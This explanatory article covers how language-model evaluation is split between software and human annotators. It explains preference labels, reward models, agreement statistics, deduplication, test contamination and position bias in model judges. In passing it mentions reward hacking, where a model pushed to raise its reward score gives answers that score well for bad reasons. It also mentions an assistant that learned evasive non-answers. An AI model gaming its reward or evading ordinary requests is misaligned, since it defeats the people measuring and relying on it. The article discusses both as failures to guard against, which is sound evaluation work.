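# Dividing the evaluation of language models between automated checks and human experts

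## What work is being divided, and why not give it all to one side?

Much of the training and testing of language models relies on comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Developers collect hundreds of thousands of these marks and use them to train models towards the preferred kind of answer and to find out which of several finished models gives better answers. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of them marked as better. An annotator is the person who marks it, in most projects a crowd worker, and an expert is an annotator with professional knowledge of the field. A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers.

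Models write answers far faster than people can read them, so software has to do some of the reading. How much it should do, and which parts, depends on what the evaluation involves.

### One pair, from prompt to use

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replies with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer.

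Zuma left office in 2018, so the choice looks easy. But the label records only which answer was chosen, so nobody can tell from the data whether the correct name or the polite caveat decided it. A model that trains on thousands of such pairs may learn to favor caveats. Lambert (2026) also points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

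In a typical training project, a pair of answers goes through five stages. The first is collection, in which developers gather prompts and have models answer them. They preferably use the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently and the model learns less from comparisons of an unrelated model's answers. The second is screening, in which software removes or flags duplicates, broken answers and contamination (overlap between the training and test data) before anyone judges the quality of the answers.

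The next step is labelling. The annotator sees both answers side by side and marks a point on a scale, for instance five points from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points, which leaves no room for a tie, and then reduced each mark to A or B before training, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. Consistency checks then test whether labels that ought to agree do so. For example, an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answer when it is on the right should still prefer it when it is on the left. The pair goes into use only after these checks.

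Lambert, who has run such projects, says a smaller contract, at around $500,000, might deliver weekly batches of data over six weeks. Buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality, and they hope the data will visibly improve the model by week four or five. Some of the labels they pay for are not used in any final model.

### From choices to scores

Training needs a number for each answer, and annotators supply only choices. Developers bridge the gap with a reward model: a model trained on preference pairs to give each answer a numerical score. Usually they take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that returns a single number. To connect the numbers with the choices they use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

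P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer's chance is about 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Because the chance depends only on the gap, scores of 7 and 6 give the same probabilities as scores of 1 and 0, and a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

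To fit the model, developers minimise the average of −log P over all the pairs, where P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose the annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer and the reward model scores it one point above the Zuma answer. The model then gave that choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss about 1.31, and training would push the Ramaphosa score up relative to the Zuma score. A wrong label does damage because it pushes the scores in the wrong direction, and the push is stronger on an obvious pair than on a close call. If the reward model rightly puts one answer three points ahead and a careless annotator has marked the other, the loss is about 3.05.

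The reward model then scores millions of new answers. Further training shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The penalty is needed because a model trained hard enough to raise its score will produce answers that score well for bad reasons. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, doesn't use a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

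To use the formula for evaluation, we only need to score each model instead of each answer. If one model scores 1 point higher than another, its answers win about 73% of comparisons between them. A gap in Elo points predicts the result of a chess game in much the same way. Liu and colleagues stress that training and model ranking share this structure. Both also share its weakness, which is the assumption that all labelers judge quality on the same scale, with some random error.

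### Raw agreement and kappa

To find out how far the labels can be trusted, developers have two annotators label the same pairs and measure raw agreement, the share of pairs on which both make the same choice. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree on about 50 pairs out of 100, so agreement on 75 is only about 25 more than chance would produce.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes chance into account:

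kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often the annotators pick each answer, so kappa can differ even when raw agreement is the same. If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs and each picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If they still agree on 75% but each picks the first answer 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. Over 1,000 pairs, the annotators in the second case would agree on "first" 675 times, compared with 640 by chance, and on "second" 75 times, compared with 40 by chance.

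Annotators who usually choose the first answer may be lazy or biased towards whatever comes first. They may also be right, if someone always put the stronger model's answer first, and in that case kappa gives good annotators a low score. Shuffling the order of the answers removes this ambiguity. No agreement statistic can detect an error that both annotators share.

### How models came to do part of the judging

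Learning from human comparisons took its modern form in games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents that could not see the task's score. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. A reward model learned from these choices and scored everything else, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and a task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The team found that comparisons were easier to give than numerical ratings in some domains and just as useful. They also assumed that one response in ten was a random guess, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95% and limits how much a wrong label can affect the reward model.

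Serious work on training language models with human labels began around 2019, and by 2022 it was using tens of thousands of them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to do without some of these labels. They had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers according to about ten written principles, while humans still judged helpfulness. They then trained a reward model on both sets of labels. Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained with human labels for harm.

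That result is good evidence that AI feedback can work, but weaker evidence that it beats human feedback. Anthropic's earlier crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the assistant learned to give them. For the new comparison, the researchers told crowd workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Part of the gain may come from that better instruction, which human annotators could also have followed. Bai and colleagues also started from a model that had learned to be helpful from human feedback.

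Systematic use of language models as judges for evaluation began a year later. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 questions. It also compared them with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors question two anonymous models and pick a winner. The main finding was that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, and this did a great deal to make the method respectable.

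The result is old, as are the models tested, but how it was calculated is still instructive. On the first round of questions, GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of cases and people agreed with each other in 81%, counting only votes without a tie. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The higher GPT-4 figure excludes more than a third of the GPT-4–human comparisons, including those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Random guessing would score 50% without ties and 33% with them. A kappa-style correction for chance puts GPT-4's agreement with people at roughly 0.7 without ties and 0.5 with them. Agreement also ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so any average depends on how many easy pairs the test contains.

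### The case for each side

The clearest argument for automation is price. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a model judge costs under one cent. The judge's price is based on GPT-4o, an old model, so it is only good to an order of magnitude. Even so, labeling 100,000 pairs would cost at least $100,000 with people and less than $1,000 with a judge. Speed matters as much. A team that changes its mind about what it wants can rewrite the judge's instruction and relabel everything, while new human labels would require another contract. Ten written principles are also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private choices, an advantage that Bai and colleagues rightly emphasize.

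A believer in automation can go further and question whether human labels should be the standard, since annotators tire, rush and misread. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's reasoning in cases where they had disagreed with it, they called the reasoning reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34% of the time. Some may have deferred to a fluent explanation, but others surely noticed that they had been wrong.

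If the aim is to build an assistant that people prefer, an automated judge's verdict is a prediction of what a person would choose after careful thought. Agreement between automated judges can't show that the prediction is right, so evaluators still have to ask people. This argument for using people doesn't apply where a task has a checkable answer, as in much of mathematics, because a program can mark one answer right and the other wrong without relying on anyone's taste.

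People can also notice problems that the instructions don't mention. A model judge relies on its prompt and what it learned in training, and when those miss a problem, it misses that problem every time. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by putting a rephrased copy of a list before the original, which added no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. Later judges have improved, but this kind of failure is general. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while synthetic labels are clean with a lot of bias. Three annotators who are each right 75% of the time and err independently reach about 84% by majority vote, but asking a judge three times doesn't correct an error it makes every time.

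As a rule of thumb it holds up fairly well, though human bias is not always small. The crowd workers who rewarded evasive answers shared the same bias, so hiring more of them would not have corrected it. The project recovered because researchers looked at how their assistant behaved and disliked what they saw. This is a reason to have people examine a model's behavior, though perhaps less of a reason to buy human labels in bulk. Bai and colleagues warn that automating supervision may obscure how decisions are made.

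Neither case settles who should do "the evaluation", because the word covers several jobs with different demands. The pair about the South African president goes through four of them. The first is screening, which means finding out whether the question is already in the dataset or in a test the model will later take. The second is checking whether the label holds when the two answers are swapped and whether it fits the labels on similar pairs. The third is prioritising, which means ranking the remaining pairs by how much a person's attention would add. This pair would probably rank low, since one of the names is simply out of date.

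Deciding means choosing the better answer. The result is a silver label if a model makes the choice and no person individually verifies it, or a gold label if a person verifies it under a fixed protocol. Even a project that lets a model judge decide nearly everything needs some human labels as a calibration set, a sample used to measure and correct for the judge's errors.

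## What can software remove before anyone reads the data?

Public preference data needs a lot of screening. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 40 public sources to gather 40 million preference pairs for training reward models. When sources like these contain data copied from one another, the same pair appears several times in the combined data.

### Broken records and exact copies

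The simplest checks are of format. Liu and colleagues delete any pair in which one of the answers has "None" in place of its text. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) started with 80,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and removed every prompt shorter than 16 characters. Such a rule removes greetings and stray keystrokes, but it can also remove real questions in languages that need fewer characters. About 3% of the conversations in that dataset were in Chinese, in which "Who is the president of South Africa?" takes seven characters. Someone should therefore check what even a simple rule deletes.

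Exact copies are also easy to find. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and identical texts always get the same number. Different texts can also get the same number, but with a good 128-bit hash the chance is negligible. Software goes through the data once, stores each number, and drops any record whose number is already stored. Checking 40 million records directly against one another would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

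The text included in the hash determines which pairs are removed as duplicates. Liu and colleagues hash the conversation so far, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together, so they keep pairs that have the same prompt but different answers. They also keep both copies of a pair on which annotators disagreed, because the chosen and rejected answers are swapped. Sorting the two answers alphabetically before hashing would give both copies the same hash, making it possible to find these contradictions, which are useful evidence of labelling errors.

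Duplicate records skew training because training averages the loss over all records. A pair that appears ten times counts ten times, so the reward model fits a few popular prompts better and the rest worse. If the copies have conflicting labels, such as three for answer A and one for answer B, the best fit gives A a 75% chance of being preferred, which is a reward gap of about 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Keeping one copy at random would leave a one-in-four chance of keeping the minority label, so it is better to merge the copies and record the votes.

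Copies also spoil tests, because one copy may end up in the training data and another in the test set. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the effect by planting test questions in the general text on which language models first train. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model correctly answered 52% of unseen questions, 68% of those it had seen four times, and 95% of those it had seen 144 times. Further training can undo much of this. A half-trained 7-billion-parameter model gained 17 points from seeing test questions four times, then lost 87% of that gain during the first 13% of its remaining training. Preference training is short and comes late, so the model probably sees much less new data afterwards that could make it forget the copies.

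### Near copies and MinHash

Hashing a whole text misses a copy as soon as one character differs. To catch near copies, software breaks each text into overlapping word sequences and measures how many of them two texts have in common. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity, J, is the number of word sequences that occur in both texts, divided by the number that occur in at least one. For example, "Who is the president of South Africa?" has five three-word sequences, and "Who is the current president of South Africa?" has six. They share three of eight different sequences, so J is 3/8, or 0.375. Counting single words instead gives 7/8, or 0.875. One extra word changes many of the sequences in a short text, so comparing prompts requires shorter sequences than comparing web pages.

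Computing J for every pair of texts would take too long. MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find near-identical web pages, avoids most of that computation. Software hashes each sequence in a text to a number and keeps only the smallest. Each sequence in the two texts' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the texts' minimums match only if the sequence with that hash occurs in both. The chance of a match is therefore J. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each text a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates J.

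Comparing all the signatures with each other would still be slow. So software cuts each signature into 20 bands of 5 numbers, known as rows, and groups texts that have an identical band. Two texts become candidates if all five numbers agree in at least one band. For two texts with similarity s, a given band agrees with probability s^5, and all 20 bands fail to agree with probability (1 − s^5)^20. This gives

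P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s^5)^20

At a similarity of 0.75, s^5 is about 0.237, the chance that all 20 bands fail is about 0.004, and the two texts become candidates 99.6% of the time. At 0.4, s^5 is about 0.010 and the figure is 19%. Dividing the same 100 numbers into 10 bands of 10 rows gives a much stricter filter:

| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 rows | 10 bands of 10 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19% | 0.1% |
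| 0.5 | 47% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 99.6% | 44% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Software then calculates the actual similarity of each candidate pair. It makes sense to select too many candidates rather than too few, because checking a false candidate takes little computing time, whereas a missed pair is never compared.

Benchmarks are small enough to check for duplicates with slower methods. Bordt and colleagues used Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, and adjusted it for length. They found that every benchmark in common use contains near-duplicate questions, or questions whose text gives away the answer to another.

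### Similar meaning

None of these methods detects paraphrases well. "Name South Africa's head of state" shares no three-word sequence with either question above. An embedding model can help because it turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and values near 0 for most unrelated texts. But questions about the same topic also score high, even when their answers differ, as with "Who is president of South Africa now?" and "Who was president of South Africa in 1995?"

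Embeddings can also compare the two answers within a preference pair. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) did this for four public training datasets. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, had many more pairs of similar answers than UltraFeedback, a dataset with model-written answers and labels. A likely reason is that HH-RLHF's answers came from models of the same family.

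Removing pairs of answers that barely differ, which seem to teach little, made little difference to reward models with a billion parameters or more, though it often helped one with 350 million. Shen and colleagues tested this by training only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and comparing the result with training on a random sample of the same size.

Deleting pairs of similar answers has little benefit and can discard useful comparisons. "The president is Jacob Zuma" and "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa" differ only by a name, but the name determines whether the answer is correct. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes pairs like this, made by changing a word or so to introduce a factual error. A similarity score can't distinguish such a pair from two equally good answers with slightly different wording.

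### Overlap with test sets

Software checks for contamination by comparing the training data with the test. The standard method is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that models read). Lambert reports that the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, searched popular datasets for 8-grams from their test prompts. They found that UltraFeedback overlapped with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions; NuminaMath with the mathematics test MATH; Evol-CodeAlpaca with the programming test HumanEval; and WildChat with safety tests.

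Longer sequences produce fewer chance matches. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, flags a training task if any 13-token stretch of it matches a test task. By that standard, its own dataset had no overlap with two benchmarks, and the highest overlap among the other datasets was 0.5%. But a test prompt shorter than the sequence can't match at all, so an 8-word search would miss the seven-word question about South Africa.

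Common phrases cause the opposite problem. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of web text for general training, flagged a page only if it contained both a test question and at least one of its answer options, but this still produced many false alarms. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counts two writing prompts as a match only if they are identical or share both an n-gram and something specific, such as a quoted title or a named person. This rule removed only 27 of 12,999 training prompts.

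*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its models, combines the methods. For verbatim overlap, the developers calculate what share of a test question's 8- and 13-grams also occurs in the training prompt. For overlap in meaning, they split both texts into overlapping 512-byte windows and take the highest cosine similarity between a window from one and a window from the other, so that a test question inside a long prompt can still be detected. If a pair scores at least 0.75 on meaning or 0.5 on verbatim overlap, a language model labels the kind of overlap and rates its severity, and the developers remove serious cases. False alarms from the first two measures are easier to tolerate because the language model checks every pair they flag.

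### The Skywork-Reward 80K case

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled about 80,000 training pairs from seven public datasets. Their larger reward model then ranked first on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 preference pairs. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher. RewardBench's maintainers later warned the team that about 5,000 prompts from one source, Magpie Ultra, might overlap with the test.

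Test questions got into Magpie Ultra without anyone copying them in on purpose. Its creators gave Llama 3.1 405B only the opening of a conversation and let it write the user's question. The maintainers suspect that Llama had already trained on the test prompts, some of which come from widely used training sets, and reproduced questions from memory. A developer who checked only for known test files among the sources would have found nothing wrong.

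The maintainers' script, which looks for n-grams between 7 and 13 long, found matches in other popular datasets too:

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

The left-hand column counts affected test prompts, and the right-hand column must count training prompts. Liu and colleagues label it simply "contaminated prompts", but 15,349 is far more than the number of pairs in RewardBench. Cleaning removed 92% of these training prompts but reduced the number of affected test prompts by only about a third, because the team cleaned Magpie Ultra and left scattered matches in the other sources. The number of matching training prompts per affected test prompt fell from about eight to about one.

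Retraining the reward models on the cleaned data raised their average scores, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion one. The scores should have fallen if the models had benefited from the overlap. The team writes that every category except Chat improved, but this is true only of the smaller model. In the larger one, Chat rose slightly and Chat Hard, which contains trickier comparisons, fell from 91.4 to 89.9. Removing all the remaining matches too barely changed the results.

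These gains are small enough to be noise. In a later experiment by the same team, reward models trained on three comparable subsets of data differed by up to 0.6 points. The team also used a validation set to decide when to stop the retraining, which may have contributed to the gains. Across seven benchmarks in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the smaller model retrained on cleaned data averages 1.0 point lower than the original, while the larger one averages 0.7 points higher. These results suggest that cleaning had no consistent effect on quality.

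Liu and colleagues suspect that the overlap didn't help because many of the removed pairs expressed preferences at odds with RewardBench's. A simpler explanation is that only the questions had leaked. A reward model that has seen a test prompt must still choose between two answers that may be new to it, and the labels on the Magpie pairs came from another reward model, not from the test. Bordt and colleagues' experiment suggests that leaking questions with their correct answers would be more dangerous. Even so, nobody can know before retraining whether a given overlap matters, and a ranking is hard to trust when several of the leading models have trained on parts of the test.

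### Sorting out the false alarms

The team filtered the 40-million-pair dataset more thoroughly, using the same script to remove any pair that shared a 13-gram with an opening prompt from any of their test benchmarks. When they inspected the flagged pairs by hand, about 23% were false alarms.

Liu and colleagues then widened the search to sequences of 5 to 13 words and applied it to both answers as well as the prompt. Five-word sequences often match because they are common phrases, such as "write a Python function that", so they used a language model, Qwen3-235B, to separate these from real copies. It found no real contamination among the new matches. They repeated the deduplication and the test-set search before every round of labelling, and allowed no overlap in the pairs that people had verified.

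This is good evidence that few long copies were left, but it depends on the judge being right. Someone could check that with little effort by reading a sample of the matches it dismissed. A search that starts from shared words also can't find a test question that has been put in different words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic variants can all survive exact deduplication.

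Song and colleagues looked for signs of such leaks in how models behave. They gave models 100 multiple-choice questions, either unchanged or combined from several versions with parts deleted, reworded and padded with noise. Many models sometimes did better with the altered versions, which the team takes as a sign that scattered clues had triggered recall of memorized test material. That may be right, but several rewordings can also make a question clearer, and 100 questions is a small sample.

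Before software removes repeated requests, it needs to know where each copy came from. If 50 out of 1,000 users ask for help with a cover letter, the repetition reflects what people want, and removing 49 of the requests would make the data less like real use. The same text could also appear 50 times because someone merged overlapping datasets, in which case the repetition doesn't reflect demand. For evaluation, a sensible compromise is to keep one copy and weight it by the number of real users who asked. In any case, developers should keep all copies of a request on the same side of the split between training and test data.

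### Setting the threshold

Every method except exact hashing needs a cut-off, and cut-offs don't transfer well between projects, so someone has to read examples to set one. The 0.75 cut-off in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* applies to the best-matching passages under one embedding model, while Shen and colleagues' 0.8 applies to whole answers under another.

A practical way to choose the similarity cut-off for removing copies is to divide the candidates into narrow ranges of similarity and have a person read perhaps 50 from each range on both sides of the proposed cut-off. Suppose 45 of the 50 candidates between 0.80 and 0.85 are real copies, but only 10 of the 50 between 0.70 and 0.75 are. The cut-off then belongs somewhere around 0.75 to 0.80, and the person should sample that range next.

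Reading only the flagged items reveals false alarms but not missed copies, so it is important to read items below the cutoff too. The lower ranges usually contain many more candidates, so even a low rate can mean a lot of copies. For example, 20% of 20,000 candidates is 4,000 copies. A sample of 50 with no copies is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

Liu and colleagues used a language model to search their data for personal information. The model flagged about 28,000 records and graded them from 0 to 3 for sensitivity. People read a random sample from each grade and found no real personal information in the samples from grades 0 and 1, which left about 4,700 records in grades 2 and 3 for a closer look.

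How strict the filter should be also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly removing a few thousand pairs out of 80,000 does little harm, so developers can filter training data aggressively for overlap with their tests. But if the matches are in a test of 500 questions that experts wrote by hand, a person should read each match before deleting anything.

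## How do consistency checks find wrong labels and faulty test questions?

Preference pairs that pass screening are intact, distinct and absent from the tests, but their labels may still be wrong. Having people read every pair again would cost as much as the first round of labelling. Consistency checks are cheaper because software only has to compare labels that should agree. A conflict shows that at least one label is wrong, but usually not which one.

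### Showing the same pair twice

The simplest check is to give annotators a pair of answers they labelled some days earlier, without telling them it is a repeat. Someone who picks the Ramaphosa answer on Monday and the Zuma answer on Thursday made a mistake at least once or changed their mind. One conflict means little, but the rate of conflicts over many repeated pairs shows how carefully a person works.

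Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator considers a share η of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Even a careful annotator gives a different label the second time with probability δ/2. The chance of getting the same label twice is then

P(same label) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, an annotator who is careful on 80% of pairs repeats 86% of their labels, and one who is careful on 95% repeats about 93%. With 100 repeated pairs, the margin of error on the 86% is about 7 points either way, so telling these two annotators apart with any confidence takes a couple of hundred repeated pairs.

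Buyers of data more often have an expert relabel a sample, but this works badly on questions where careful people disagree. Suppose 70% of careful people would choose answer A over answer B, and the expert also has a 70% chance of choosing A. A careful annotator would then agree with the expert 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. If asked again, the careful annotator would match their own earlier label 95% of the time.

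This advantage comes from a model of how annotators behave, not from a trial in which people relabelled pairs. Real annotators may recognise a pair and copy their earlier choice. Someone who always clicks on the left answer will also repeat every label, so it makes sense to swap the positions of the two answers the second time.

Whether a model judge repeats its verdict depends on its settings. Language models normally choose each word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, switched the randomness off and had four small open models judge 100 pairs twice in the same order. None of the verdicts changed, as expected from software with no random step. This consistency is not evidence that the verdicts are good.

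Verdicts do change when the randomness is on. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same answers to 29 questions 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict for that question. If every question had this rate, a majority of three runs would give the usual verdict about 95% of the time. Yagubyan needed 11 runs to reach 95% because the instability was concentrated in a few questions. The median rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of the questions had rates above 20%. Extra runs are therefore most useful on questions where the first few disagree. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of these changes may be due to order rather than chance.

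### Swapping the two answers

Position bias is a judge's preference for an answer because of where it appears. To detect it, evaluators show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Under the usual rule, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they keep the verdict if the judge picks the same answer both times and otherwise record a tie.

Suppose two models are equally good, and a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 40% of pairs and judges the other 60% on their merits. If one model's answers always come first, that model wins all of the 40% and half of the 60%, for a total of 70%. With the swap rule, it wins 30% and ties 40%, and counting each tie as half a win gives the correct 50%.

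Shaik and colleagues measured how often four judges changed their verdict when the order was swapped. The judges did so for 32% to 50% of 534 pairs from JudgeBench, which supplies a reference verdict for every pair, and for 17% to 38% of 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench. We can be fairly sure that the order caused these changes, because swapping altered 19 to 47 of 100 verdicts that had stayed the same when the comparison was simply repeated.

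The largest of these judges has only 8 billion parameters, but better models can have the same problem. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects. When it chose the original in only one order, its explanation for that correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, as graded by another model. So in most of these cases the model was able to find the flaw, but it still chose the flawed design when the order changed.

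The direction of the bias varies too. In *Tampered ML*, models that succeeded in only one order often did so when the original came first. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite tendency in comparisons of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts in 908 cases, favoring the second summary in 794 and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer such cases and a weaker preference. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini prefers the first answer, but his evidence is doubtful. His flip rates only make sense if "A" refers to the same answer in every run, in which case a majority for A on 72% of questions doesn't show a preference for the first position. Evaluators can't rely on a standard correction, so they need to measure the bias for each judge on each kind of task.

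Some tasks present material in a particular order, which a consistency check can reverse. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes after reading arguments for both sides, then reversed the order of the parties. Eight of the judge models had a significant position bias, and individual outcomes changed more than a constant lean towards one side would explain.

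The measuring method can also exaggerate the bias. To save money, some evaluators force the judge to answer at once and read only its first token, instead of letting it write out a verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which judges would not naturally have begun with a verdict. The forced answer changed with the order in 90% of these pairs, compared with 48% when the judge was allowed to finish. Accuracy moved by less than one point in most conditions, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the distortion.

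Swapping doubles the number of judgements, so Shaik and colleagues tried to predict the second one instead. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair whose verdict would change and one whose verdict would not, the classifier ranked them correctly 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. This might help decide which pairs to swap, but the team did not test how much it would save, and it can't be used on closed models whose activations are hidden.

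### Cycles

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each verdict can stay the same when the comparison is repeated and the order of the answers is swapped, yet no ranking of the three answers fits all three verdicts. The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent this cycle either. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score, which makes every comparison a 50% prediction, so the model learns nothing from the three labels.

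Software can count cycles without inspecting every triple. If a judge has compared all pairs among n answers without ties, and answer i has won w_i times, then

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triples, and the sum counts the triples in which one answer beats both others. With four answers that win 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, there are 4 triples and the sum is 3 + 1 = 4, so there are no cycles. If they win 2, 2, 1 and 1 times, the sum is 2 and there are two cycles. A judge that picked winners by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average.

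Actual rates can be much lower. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2% for GPT-4o's labels on Nectar, a dataset with several answers to each prompt. These labels allowed ties, so the comparison with 25% is only rough. GPT-4o produced fewer cycles than the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Asking judges to reason before comparing two answers made them more accurate but also produced more cycles, so fewer cycles do not always mean better judgement.

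*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that cycles are more common among items of similar quality, which makes sense because a small error can reverse a close comparison. A low rate of cycles may therefore reflect answers that are easy to rank. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) allows for this by comparing groups of three models with different gaps in their win rates.

When a cycle turns up, software can't identify which of the three labels to reverse. *ELSPR* (2025) treats the comparisons as a graph, with an arrow for each preference, and removes cyclic preferences from the data used to train judges. This is reasonable when data is plentiful, but some cycles reflect sincere preferences. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on brevity. Someone who always picks the answer that wins on two of the three criteria will choose A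 over B, B over C, and C over A without making a mistake.

A cycle can't occur if the judge gives each answer a single score and software compares the scores. But the scores may still be wrong, and there will be no cycle to reveal the error.

### Hidden questions with known answers

The checks so far compare labels with other labels from the same source. Hidden questions let the buyer compare labels with answers it already knows. These questions are mixed in with the normal work, and in theory annotators can't tell which ones they are.

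The number of hidden questions matters a good deal. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will get two out of two right 25% of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, they will pass only about 5% of the time, while an annotator who is right 95% of the time will pass 99% of the time. If the pass mark were ten, that annotator would fail 40% of the time.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that hidden questions should have a clear answer and look like the other questions. They pick candidates from the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with over 90% of the existing labels in the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

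They then paid 90 annotators to pick the safer of two answers in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were hidden questions, and they promised a bonus to anyone who got both right. For half of the annotators, the hidden questions looked like ordinary ones. Those who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven pairs, and the rest scored 81.1%. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular response. In this group, those who got both right scored 90.3%, and the rest scored 83.3%.

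So questions that blend in seem to separate careful from careless annotators better, but the evidence is weak. A gap of 11 points is less than one question out of seven, and each half had only 45 people. Also, a reward model's most certain pairs are easy, so they can expose someone who isn't reading, but not someone who reads carefully and lacks the knowledge to judge a harder pair. The team sensibly suggests that experts check the candidates, since otherwise annotators may lose a bonus for disagreeing with a reward model's mistake.

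### Labels that a model finds unlikely

A trained reward model can check labels on pairs that were labelled only once. If it gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 3%, somebody should probably review the pair.

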